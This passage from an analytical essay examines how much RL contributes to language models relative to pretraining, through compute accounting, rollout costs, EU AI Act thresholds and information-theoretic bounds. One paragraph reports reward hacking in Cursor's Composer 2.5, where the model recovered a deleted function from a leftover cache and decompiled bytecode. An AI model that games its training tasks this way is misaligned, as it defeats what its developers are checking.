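- Pretraining at a utilization of 0.25 takes 3.4 million GPU-hours, or $6.7 million at $2 per hour.
- RL at a utilization of 0.10 takes 0.84 million GPU-hours, or $1.7 million.

RL is 10% of pretraining in FLOP but 25% in GPU-hours. It is also 25% in dollars if every GPU-hour costs the same. If the developer paid $3 per GPU-hour for pretraining and $1.50 for RL on older chips, the dollar figure would fall to 12.5%.

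Within the assumed ranges, the same 10% of FLOP can correspond to very different amounts of processor time:

| Pretraining utilization | RL utilization | RL GPU-hours compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 7.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 70% |
| 0.35 | 0.01 | 350% |

The last row uses a value from the appendix to the same analysis, where the range for RL utilization is 0.01 to 0.10 instead of 0.05 to 0.20. The lower range fits R1-Zero better, since its utilization was about 0.024.

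Converting to FLOP can also change the disclosed figures. If DeepSeek-V3.2's 10% is a share of spending, and utilization was 0.25 in pretraining and 0.10 in post-training, then post-training used about 4% as many FLOP as pretraining. If Cursor's comparison for Composer 1.5 was in GPU-hours, "more than 100%" could mean little more than 40% in FLOP at the same utilizations.

FLOP seems the better unit for the ratio argument, because an idle chip can't change a model's weights. But a developer deciding how to split a budget compares marginal returns per dollar, so the economic argument for counting compute doesn't apply directly to FLOP.

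The comparison also depends on which runs are included. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. RL may account for a larger share of the total than of the final runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives about nine days for post-training and says the team ran each stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of RL is less developed. Discarded experiments don't directly change the model's weights, so a count meant to measure influence on the model should probably exclude them, even though they are part of the compute needed to do RL.

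### What equal marginal returns imply

A reader of Byrnes's post made the economic argument against him, asking why companies would use 20% or more of their compute for RL if it is so much less efficient than imitation. The 20% figure was a guess, but the question would apply to any substantial share.

Pretraining has become less productive at the margin, which partly explains why labs spend so much on RL. By one estimate, the reducible part of the pretraining loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Since 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.89, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the remaining reducible loss. If RL is competing with the last and least productive dollars of pretraining, labs can spend a lot on it even if it hasn't contributed much overall.

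The split of compute between pretraining and RL is a poor guide to how much each contributes in total, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a developer has ten units of compute. Successive units of pretraining add 40, 20, 10, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a benchmark score, and a ninth would add less than 1. Two units of RL add 2 and 1 points, and a third would add less than 1. The best split is eight units of pretraining to two of RL, and RL accounts for 3 of the 89 points. Now suppose the first unit of RL adds 60 points instead of 2. The best split is still eight to two, because the last unit of each still adds 1 point, but RL now accounts for 61 of 147 points. RL's share of the improvement has risen from 3% to 41%, while its share of compute has stayed at 20%.

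The split does show how small cuts to each budget would compare, provided a dollar buys the same small improvement in either stage. The damage from a 1% cut is then proportional to the size of the budget. With 80% of spending on pretraining and 20% on RL, cutting RL by 1% would reduce performance a quarter as much as cutting pretraining by 1%. This helps the developer decide where to spend next, but the ratio argument is about the effect of each whole stage on the model.

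In practice the contributions may not even be separable. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human chess games, then applied SFT and finally RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted the following law for the success rate R on a single attempt:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C is the RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g to the success rate, so the return on the next FLOP of RL is inversely proportional to the RL compute already used. But g rises with the number of pretraining tokens, so some of the benefit of pretraining comes from making later RL more effective. There is no obvious way to credit that benefit to one stage. The law also can't give RL's total contribution, because it describes only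 the range of compute that the experiments covered, and the formula goes to minus infinity as C approaches zero.

The experiment also gives the economic argument some support. According to the fitted law, the best RL share rises with the total budget, from about 20% of FLOP for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. One would therefore expect sensible developers at the leading companies to devote a growing share of compute to RL. These percentages are close to the 20% guessed for frontier models, but that is probably a coincidence, since the experiment used tiny models that play chess.

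Real developers may not have reached the balance that the argument assumes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that too little investment in post-training limits open models. If that is right, earlier compute splits reflected habit or technical difficulty more than they reflected equal returns. Developers also need reliable RL algorithms and enough suitable tasks before extra compute is useful, so a low RL share may only mean that one of these was missing.

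### Returns in capability and changes in disposition

The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on how the developer measures success. Shen and colleagues found that larger budgets favored more RL when they scored models on a single attempt at each puzzle. When they counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. A measure of honesty or reward seeking could favor yet another split, and a developer who isn't optimizing for those traits has no reason to look for it.

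Developers do train some dispositions deliberately. Cursor rewarded communication and coding style in Composer 2's training, and added more rewards when the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. These corrections cover behavior that Cursor noticed and that its customers would dislike. RL's share of compute still doesn't measure how much the model's character has changed, because the same amount of RL compute can reinforce a bad habit or remove one.

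RL can produce behavior that the developer didn't intend, as it did in Cursor's Composer 2.5. In some training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. In one case the model found a leftover Python type-checking cache and reverse-engineered its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools and described them as reward hacking, which it linked to creating synthetic tasks at large scale.

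## Whether generated rollouts should count

Total RL compute includes the compute used to generate rollouts, but only the update that follows changes the model's weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, generation took about a third of the RL FLOP, scoring by the reference model a sixth, and the updates half. One could count all of this, only the updates, or only the tokens that the model trained on. For R1-Zero, RL comes to between 0.20% and 0.4% of pretraining, depending on the choice, but the gap is wider when a developer generates many rollouts and trains on few of them.

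There are reasonable arguments for and against counting generated rollouts. A developer could generate a billion rollouts, delete them all and still have exactly the same model, which suggests that generation shouldn't count. But the update requires attempts that differ in quality, and on hard problems the model may need a great many attempts to produce a good one.

### How much of the running time generation takes

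Generation usually takes longer than the rest of an RL step. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for each part of the step for a 14-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with eight attempts per question and a limit of 16,000 tokens. *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues) reports timings for two runs with 8-billion-parameter models. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a coding agent of the same size, which worked on software problems in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Much of the RollArt team had also worked on RollPacker.

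| Run | Generation | Weight update | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 14B (Gao and colleagues, 2025) | 72% | 23% | 5% scoring |
| Code, 14B (the same) | 66% | 21% | 13% scoring |
| Answers scored by a second model, 14B (the same) | 71% | 22% | 7% scoring |
| Reasoning, 8B (Iso and colleagues) | 65–72% | not stated | not stated |
| Coding agent, 8B (Gao and colleagues, 2026) | 54% | 23% | 15% starting sandboxes, 8% the rest |

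Generation's share is lower for the coding agent partly because the system has to start the sandboxes. In steps where a sandbox failed, the average time rose from 366 to 513 seconds, and most of the rollout time went to starting sandboxes. Such failures occurred about once every ten steps in the team's production data. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts generation much higher, at over 90% of RL's running time, but that figure is cited from an earlier paper, not measured.

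Some newer systems generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time on separate processors, so the two jobs divide the hardware rather than the time. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a run that used 192 processors to generate rollouts for a 235-billion-parameter model and 64 to update it. The 64 still spent 30% of their time waiting. In another run, each job had 128 processors, and those updating the model waited 74% of the time.

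### Why generation is slow

A model has to generate a rollout one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor reads all the active weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with them. For example, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H800 processor reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second and can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the times for one token are:

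- Reading the weights: (28 × 10⁹) / (3.35 × 10¹²) = 8.4 milliseconds.
- Doing the arithmetic: (2 × 14 × 10⁹) / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 0.028 milliseconds.

For a single rollout, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as calculating with them. The processor can use each reading for many rollouts at once, but it would need roughly 300 of them for calculating to take as long as reading. It also has to store intermediate results for every earlier token of every rollout, which limits how many rollouts fit in memory. An update avoids this problem because the whole text already exists, so the processor can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

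An experiment in *RollArt* shows how much rollout speed can depend on memory bandwidth. Gao and colleagues compared two H800 processors with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. The H20s had less than half the arithmetic capacity but about 3.6 times the memory bandwidth. On mathematics problems with long answers, they finished the rollouts in 49% to 79% of the time the H800s took. The H800s were faster on a game with many short turns, where the model mostly reads new observations and can process their tokens in parallel.

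Rollouts also differ greatly in length. In the *RollPacker* measurements, three-quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. A system that waits for the longest response leaves many processors idle, as happened in R1-Zero's run.

Much of the time spent generating rollouts doesn't affect what the model learns. Iso and colleagues sped up generation with speculative decoding, in which a faster drafting method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The checking rule keeps the distribution of rollouts the same. In one run, generation fell from 100 to 56.6 seconds per step and the whole step became 1.4 times faster, while accuracy on held-out problems followed nearly the same curve. Rejected drafts add computation, so the method can use more FLOP but fewer GPU-hours to train essentially the same model.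 Generation time is therefore a poor measure of RL's influence, even if generation should count in some form.

### From rollout to update

Many rollouts never reach an update. In the run with 192 generating processors, Chen and colleagues started more rollouts than they needed and, once they had enough, discarded the unfinished or failed ones, which made up 60% of those started. In most steps, *RollPacker* launches 25% more questions and 25% more attempts at each question than it needs, or about 1.56 rollouts for every one it keeps.

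These systems discard slow rollouts before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. This can still affect what the model learns, because keeping the fastest attempts favors short answers. Gao and colleagues warn that dropping every question with long responses would distort the training data, so *RollPacker* saves those questions for occasional steps in which it waits for all the attempts. Its accuracy stayed close to the standard method's.

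Other systems keep unfinished rollouts. Zhou and colleagues started 512 rollouts per step, stopped when 256 were complete and resumed the rest in the next step. Text carried over from earlier steps made up about 40% of the tokens in later steps. Part of a resumed rollout therefore comes from an older version of the policy. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with the standard method, but results varied by dataset.

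Even a finished rollout adds nothing to the reward gradient if all the attempts in its group pass or all fail. In one run by Chen and colleagues, 55% of the problems had only passing attempts, and the average reward stayed flat.

Discards on this scale can reverse the balance between generation and updating. Suppose a system starts 100 rollouts of equal length, discards 60, and then drops 55% of the other 40 because their groups all passed. It trains on the remaining 18. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on, the relative costs are:

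- Without any discards: generation 100 × 2 = 200, updates 100 × 6 = 600.
- With both kinds of discard: generation 100 × 2 = 200, updates 18 × 6 = 108.

Generation compute rises from a third of update compute to nearly twice update compute. The exact ratio means little, because the example combines rates from two different runs and unfinished rollouts are rarely the same length as finished ones. But the example does show that counting only update compute can leave out most of the arithmetic in an RL run.

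The model does train on failed rollouts in a mixed group. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so the failures have as much total weight as the successes. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the passes contribute 4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9 and the failures contribute 12 × (−0.58) ≈ −6.9. Counting only the tokens of successful rollouts would leave out half of the weight in the update.

### Rollout tokens and pretraining tokens

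The argument for counting tokens trained on is that the reinforcement learning and pretraining updates are similar, and are the same for a given text when the advantage is 1. One could therefore treat each token of a successful rollout much like a pretraining token, however much compute it took to generate.

The objection is that the model wrote the rollout itself, so the text contains less that is new to it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. Training on "yes" raises the score of "yes" in proportion to 0.2, and training on "no" lowers it in proportion to 0.8. The average effect depends on where the text comes from:

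- The model's own samples: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
- Human text in which "yes" is right half the time: 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3.

Training on human text corrects the model's probabilities. Training on the model's own samples, equally weighted, leaves those probabilities unchanged apart from random noise. RL moves the model in a consistent direction only because the scores give some samples more weight than others, so it would be a mistake to treat a billion rollout tokens as equivalent to a billion tokens of new human text.

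The length of a rollout can also be misleading. Suppose a model solves a certain problem a quarter of the time, and training makes it produce only its successful rollouts, in the same proportions as before. Each of them becomes four times as likely, so the KL divergence from the old policy on that problem is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (2 bits), whether the rollouts have 50 tokens or 5,500. However, this calculation covers only one problem. The same updates may also change how the model handles other problems, and longer rollouts could matter there.

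### What the discarded attempts contribute

The opposing view is that generated rollouts should count because selection depends on the attempts that a developer discards. One model might need 1,000 attempts on average to solve a problem, while another needs only four. If the developer trains each model on one of its own successful rollouts, counting only the tokens trained on treats the two cases as equal, even though the first model's success is much further from what it usually does.

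Counting generation compute would reflect this difference but exaggerate it. The first search takes 250 times as much compute as the second. If training made the model produce only successes, the KL divergence would be only about five times as large in the first case (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats) as in the second (ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats).

The same logarithm appears in best-of-n sampling, where the model makes n attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Rank all the model's possible outputs by score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given output. For a single random attempt, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n attempts, its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 attempts must all score lower and any of the n could be the best. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

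KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n attempts. If several outputs have the same score, the selection is less precise and the divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives:

- For n = 16: 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats.
- For n = 160: 5.075 − 0.994 = 4.081 nats.

Ten times the sampling therefore raises the upper bound by about 2.25 nats. For larger n, each tenfold increase raises it by about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If influence were measured by total generation compute, the second case would have ten times the influence of the first, but its upper bound is only 2.2 times as high.

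With pass-or-fail scores, the actual divergence is usually well below the bound. If the developer picks at random among the successes, or among the failures when nothing succeeds, the results are:

| | Best of 16 | Best of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for any scores | 1.84 nats | 4.08 nats |
| Pass rate of 25% | 1.32 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Pass rate of 0.1% | 0.03 nats | 0.60 nats |

The value of generating more rollouts depends heavily on how hard the problem is, which a FLOP total doesn't show. At a pass rate of 25%, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 99% of the time, so another 144 attempts are nearly useless. At a pass rate of 0.1%, those 144 attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 15%.

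The bound also covers only one round of selection from a fixed policy, whereas RL updates the policy and samples again. If an ideal update made every new attempt as good as the best of 16 old ones, the best of 16 new attempts would match the best of 256 old ones, and the bound would rise to 4.55 nats. The second round would take 16 more attempts at the problem, compared with 240 more from the old policy. Real updates are far less effective, and learning to reproduce the best of 16 would itself take many rollouts. Still, the example shows why sampling has sharply diminishing returns between updates but not necessarily over a whole run. Generation and updating each make the other more useful, so it is hard to assign them separate shares of the result.

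Update compute is somewhat better than total compute for the ratio argument because it leaves out work that never affected the weights. But it still includes updates with zero advantage unless the developer filters them out, and it doesn't reflect how unusual the selected rollouts were. Outsiders would learn much more than they can from a single total if developers published the number of tokens generated, the number trained on with a nonzero advantage, and the pass rates.

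### How EU law counts training compute

Another reason for regulators to count discarded work is that companies may try to stay below a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) opposes rules that count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches, because developers could use such rules to omit substantial parts of a project. It recommends counting all of a project's compute and requiring developers to itemize it.

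The EU uses both a narrow and a broad count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act's rules for models that can do a wide range of tasks. In paragraph 118, the European Commission defines training compute in two ways:

- For models without systemic risk, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".
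- For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that category, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The broad count includes the compute for generating synthetic data that isn't public, even if the developer discards some of it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the selection required them. The argument for counting rollouts is the same. The broad count excludes the compute for training auxiliary models, such as reward models, and for experiments that help only through what people learn from them.

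The Commission's annex on training compute doesn't mention RL rollouts, but the Act treats RL as training. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) quotes recital 97 of the Act, which lists RL among the training methods. Rollouts fit the broad count because they are text that the developer generates privately and uses to improve the model. The narrow count is less clear. A strict reading would include only the passes that compute and apply the update, but one could argue that a rollout contributes directly because the update trains on it.

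Counting generated rollouts wouldn't change R1-Zero's classification, because even its full RL total is tiny compared with pretraining and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. It could matter for a model with much more RL.

Whether generation counts could also matter for a company that modifies someone else's model. Under paragraphs 62 to 67, the company takes on a provider's legal obligations if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose a company's RL takes 40% as many FLOP as the original training, and a quarter of that is generation. The company is over the threshold if generation counts, but not if only the updates count, since they take 30%.

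The threshold also changes if the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute. It is then a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For a model that took as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the substitute threshold for ordinary models is about 33 times lower than the normal one. R1-Zero's RL compute would be about 1% of the normal threshold but nearly 40% of the substitute.

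The European Commission doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. In late August, its Swedish-language page still offered the July 2025 documents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates guidelines on these models to both April and July 2026, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold, so the dates are probably mistakes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

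Like the ratio argument, the one-third test uses compute to predict how much a model has changed, and R1-Zero is a clear counterexample. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose fivefold during RL that used little more than a hundredth of the compute needed to trigger the test. If another company had trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek's base model, the test would not have indicated a significant change. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says each case still needs its own assessment.

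## Bits of reward and the training signal per token

RL accounted for 4.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training measured in optimizer steps, but at most about one part in six million measured in bits of reward. People who think RL has changed language models only slightly often rely on the comparison in bits, reasoning that a model can't learn more from a score than the score conveys, however much compute the developer uses to obtain it.

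### Information from a token and from a rollout

In information theory, a less probable outcome conveys more information. If a model gives the next token probability p, that token conveys −log₂ p bits. In the earlier example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so the word conveys 1.18 bits. At a probability of 0.01, it would convey 6.6 bits. The pretraining loss is the same quantity measured in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

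A pass-or-fail score has only two outcomes. If p is the pass rate, a pass conveys −log₂ p bits and a fail −log₂(1 − p). The average is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a pass/fail reward peaks at one bit, when the pass rate is 50%. It falls to 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25%, and to only 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, because the result is then nearly always the same.

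Both formulas give upper limits on what the model learns. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, uses the example "Bob's favorite color is". The model will have some loss on whatever color follows, but there is no general fact to learn. Late in pretraining, much of the remaining loss is of this kind, so counting all of it as learning overstates what pretraining contributes.

### Ord's estimate

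In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model can gain per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a token can give an untrained model about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model accounts for how common each token is, and to about 3 once it also uses the preceding text. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's final loss was similar, at 2.2 bits per token.

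Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he estimated at about 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens. At roughly 30 bits per weight, storing the weights would take about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per training token. The check is loose because it assumes that all of those bits can hold knowledge.

For RL on long reasoning problems, Ord assumed rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, so a pass-or-fail score gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks, such as software projects that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per rollout, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token. Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives gaps of at least 30,000 and 3 million. Ord was more cautious at the lower end in his own summary, where he wrote that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

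With the figures for R1-Zero, the size of the gap depends on what the bits are divided by:

- Per token trained on, pretraining conveyed about 12,000 times as much as RL (2.2 bits against one bit per 5,500 tokens).
- Per FLOP, it conveyed about 24,000 times as much.
- Per GPU-hour, it conveyed about 230,000 times as much (12 million bits against 52).

The GPU-hour figure is the largest because the processors did so little arithmetic per hour while generating rollouts.

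### The effect of the pass rate

Most rollouts convey less than one bit, because few tasks have a pass rate of exactly 50%. Ord mentions this in a footnote, and Patel made it the center of his own analysis. He writes learning efficiency as a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long rollouts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, and pass rates near 0% or 100% reduce the bits per sample. To isolate the effect of the pass rate, Patel considers one-token answers. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of 1 in 100,000. It would gain 16.6 bits from seeing the correct token, but gains only 0.00018 bits on average from learning whether its own guess is correct.

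Patel also assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model trained with RL from scratch would then spend most of its training at pass rates where RL provides almost no information. On this account, pretraining brings the model to the point where RL can work, and developers have to keep the tasks close to the model's level. Self-play does this automatically, since a system that plays an opponent of similar skill wins about half its games.

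Some of Patel's readers doubted the assumption about compute, because scaling laws describe errors or losses, not pass rates. If each tenfold fall in the error rate takes the same compute, raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% takes as much compute as raising it from zero to 90%. RL would then become useful much earlier in training than Patel's analysis suggests.

Another reader found a mistake in the comparison for pass rates above one half, which sets an average for RL against a single case for pretraining. At a 90% pass rate, the verdict conveys an average of 0.47 bits (the binary entropy), while the right token conveys 0.15 bits (−log₂ p), which makes RL appear to convey three times as much. But the 0.15 bits apply only when the model's favorite token is right. In the other 10% of cases, the text conveys at least 3.3 bits, and these cases must be included in pretraining's average. If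 there are only two possible answers, a verdict on one also settles the other, and both methods convey an average of 0.47 bits.

When there are more than two possible answers, the text conveys more information than a verdict on the model's own guess. For example, if three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right one conveys 1.49 bits on average. A verdict conveys 1 bit if the model guesses the first token, 0.88 if it guesses the second and 0.72 if it guesses the third. Weighted by how often the model would make each guess, the average is 0.91 bits.

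RL can never come out ahead in this setting, because anyone who knows the right token can work out the verdict.

### Tests of the information argument

John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to predict that training a small add-on to a model should be enough for RL. Supervised learning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but RL provides a roughly fixed amount per rollout. Since a rollout has thousands of tokens, RL provides about 1,000 times less information per token. One of the company's RL runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million trainable weights should have ample capacity for that, and such add-ons did learn as well in RL as the full model. This result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the required change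 could be simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tests the argument on a tiny network that must memorize one number between 1 and N. Supervised learning took two episodes for every N. RL with a pass-or-fail reward took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

Choosing among 100 numbers takes 6.6 bits, so at one bit per attempt, seven attempts would be enough. The network needed far more because a random guess is right only 1% of the time, so its score conveys just 0.08 bits. This supports Patel's point about low pass rates. However, the network started with no relevant knowledge, whereas a language model can already solve some of the problems when RL begins.

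### RL's share of the information

Byrnes suggests that if RL takes half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. This assumes that pretraining supplies 10,000 times as much information per unit of compute as RL. R1-Zero's figures would make RL's share smaller, at about 0.004% for equal FLOP and 0.0004% for equal GPU-hours.

Byrnes also infers that RL would account for about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates are very different. A reader objected that this doesn't follow. Since the update for a successful rollout resembles the pretraining update, a token of RL might, as a first guess, change the weights about as much as a token of pretraining. The score's single bit determines whether thousands of small updates make the rollout more or less likely, but not how large they are.

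### Bits of selection

Byrnes has another way to divide the credit, which he calls bits of selection. It counts how many times training doubles the probability that a model accomplishes a task. In his invented example, imitation raises that probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 90%:

- Imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 322 bits.
- RL: log₂(0.9 / 10⁻³) = 9.8 bits, which he rounds to 10.

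RL makes the model useful in this example, yet it supplies only 3% of the bits.

The count for imitation depends heavily on the starting point. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of writing one particular answer of 1,000 tokens. Raising that chance to the same 0.1% would count as about 16,600 bits for imitation. Most of these bits would come from learning to write coherent text at all, which has little to do with the model's aims.

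RL's bit count also depends on the length of the task, even when the model improves by the same amount. Byrnes discusses a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If RL raises the success rate of each step from 10% to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem goes from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, which is 65 bits of selection. The same improvement on a one-step problem is 3.2 bits. Byrnes notes that an untrained model would be even less likely to complete the longer task, so imitation would keep most of the credit.

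Bits of selection do have an exact meaning in the ideal case described earlier, where training makes a model produce only its successful rollouts, in the same proportions as before. At a pass rate of p, each success becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence of the new policy π′ from the old policy π, summed over the successful rollouts y, is

KL = Σ π′(y) log₂(π′(y) / π(y)) = Σ π′(y) log₂(1/p) = log₂(1/p)

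The last step works because the new probabilities add up to one. Any other policy that always solves the problem is further from the old one, so log₂(1/p) is the minimum distance the policy must move to always solve it.

The scores supply slightly more than this number of bits. Finding one success takes 1/p attempts on average, and each attempt conveys H(p), for a total of H(p)/p:

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Attempts per success | Reward bits per success | Bits needed to condition on success |
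|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 100 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

For a single problem, bits of reward are a sensible measure of how much selection has occurred, and a better one than the number of rollouts. But a training run covers thousands of problems, and the model may improve on all of them by learning one habit, such as checking its work. Summing the KL divergence over the problems would count that habit thousands of times, even though the habit might take only a few bits to specify.

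### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, responded to the information argument in July 2026. He had initially accepted it but couldn't reconcile it with what RL achieves. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of optimizer steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten.

His explanation is that RL's few bits all concern the task, while most pretraining bits concern something else, such as the exact wording of a sentence on an unrelated subject. For learning the task, those unrelated bits are noise and can obscure the relevant ones. RL can therefore move the model a short distance in a very precise direction.

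The size of this effect depends on what fraction of pretraining bits help with the task. For R1-Zero, pretraining supplied about 24,000 times as many bits per FLOP as RL, so RL would match it in useful bits per FLOP if one pretraining bit in 24,000 helped with R1-Zero's mathematics and programming tasks. A reader of Byrnes's post used one in 1,000 as an illustration. No one seems to have measured the fraction, and it surely varies by task.

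Millidge supports his explanation by comparing RL with SFT on a model's own successful rollouts. SFT has a target for every token, so by the usual count it should be far more efficient, but he says it works less well. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the information per rollout returns to a small constant when a developer builds training examples by filtering rollouts, as the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out. The model wrote the text itself, so only the filter adds new information. SFT on such text therefore doesn't provide many extra bits that could be wasted.

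Millidge agrees with Ord and Patel that RL can't supply the bits needed to learn a language from scratch. RL works when the desired behavior is already close to what the model does. He thinks this is why developers now put so much effort into mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on text that resembles the tasks they plan to use in RL.

His distinction between relevant and irrelevant bits also matters for the ratio argument, where the relevant bits would be those about character. A pretraining corpus contains a great deal of information about how honest and dishonest people write, while checking the answer to a mathematics problem provides no direct information about honesty. If RL on mathematics makes a model less honest, it does so as a side effect, and we can't predict the size of that effect from the information content of the scores.

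### Caveats and richer rewards

Ord warns that the argument could be much weaker than it first seems. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than they allow in either stage. He also notes that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that RL's low information content limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. A model could then become extremely good at the tasks its developer trained it on, but have fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

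Patel similarly concedes that RL can directly teach a model how to recover from its own mistakes. A corpus may not show this even if it explains how to do the task, because written text seldom records the thinking behind it. He adds that the valuable bits are still available only in a narrow range of pass rates.

The limit of one bit also applies only to pass-or-fail scores. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. According to *sft v rl*, a separate reward for each token would let the information grow with the length of the rollout, so the scarcity is a design choice rather than an inherent limit of RL. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, had a richer signal. One of Patel's readers pointed out that its network learned to predict the full range of moves favored by a search,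 which could supply hundreds of bits per game.

Developers may already use intermediate methods for language models. A reader of Byrnes's post described one in which a person gives a model hints until it solves a problem, and the developer then trains the model on the solution with the hints removed. The hints add human knowledge that a final score does not convey. The reader guessed that such methods could easily change estimates of RL's contribution by more than a factor of ten.

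Richer rewards can also make learning worse. In the number-memorizing experiment with ten options, the network needed 7,004 episodes when rewarded for getting closer to the target, compared with 19 when the reward was pass or fail. With 100 options, the network rewarded for getting closer still hadn't succeeded after 10,000 episodes. The blog's author thinks it converged on answers that earned partial credit.

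### What the limit does not cover

The number of reward bits limits how much the trained model can reflect about which outputs the checker approved, but not how much the model changes. Suppose a developer has two finished models, one scrupulous and one deceitful, and uses a single pass-fail test to choose which to release. The result conveys at most one bit, but it determines whether the released model is scrupulous or deceitful. In RL, the change also depends on the rollouts, the update rule and the model's existing habits, none of which count as reward.

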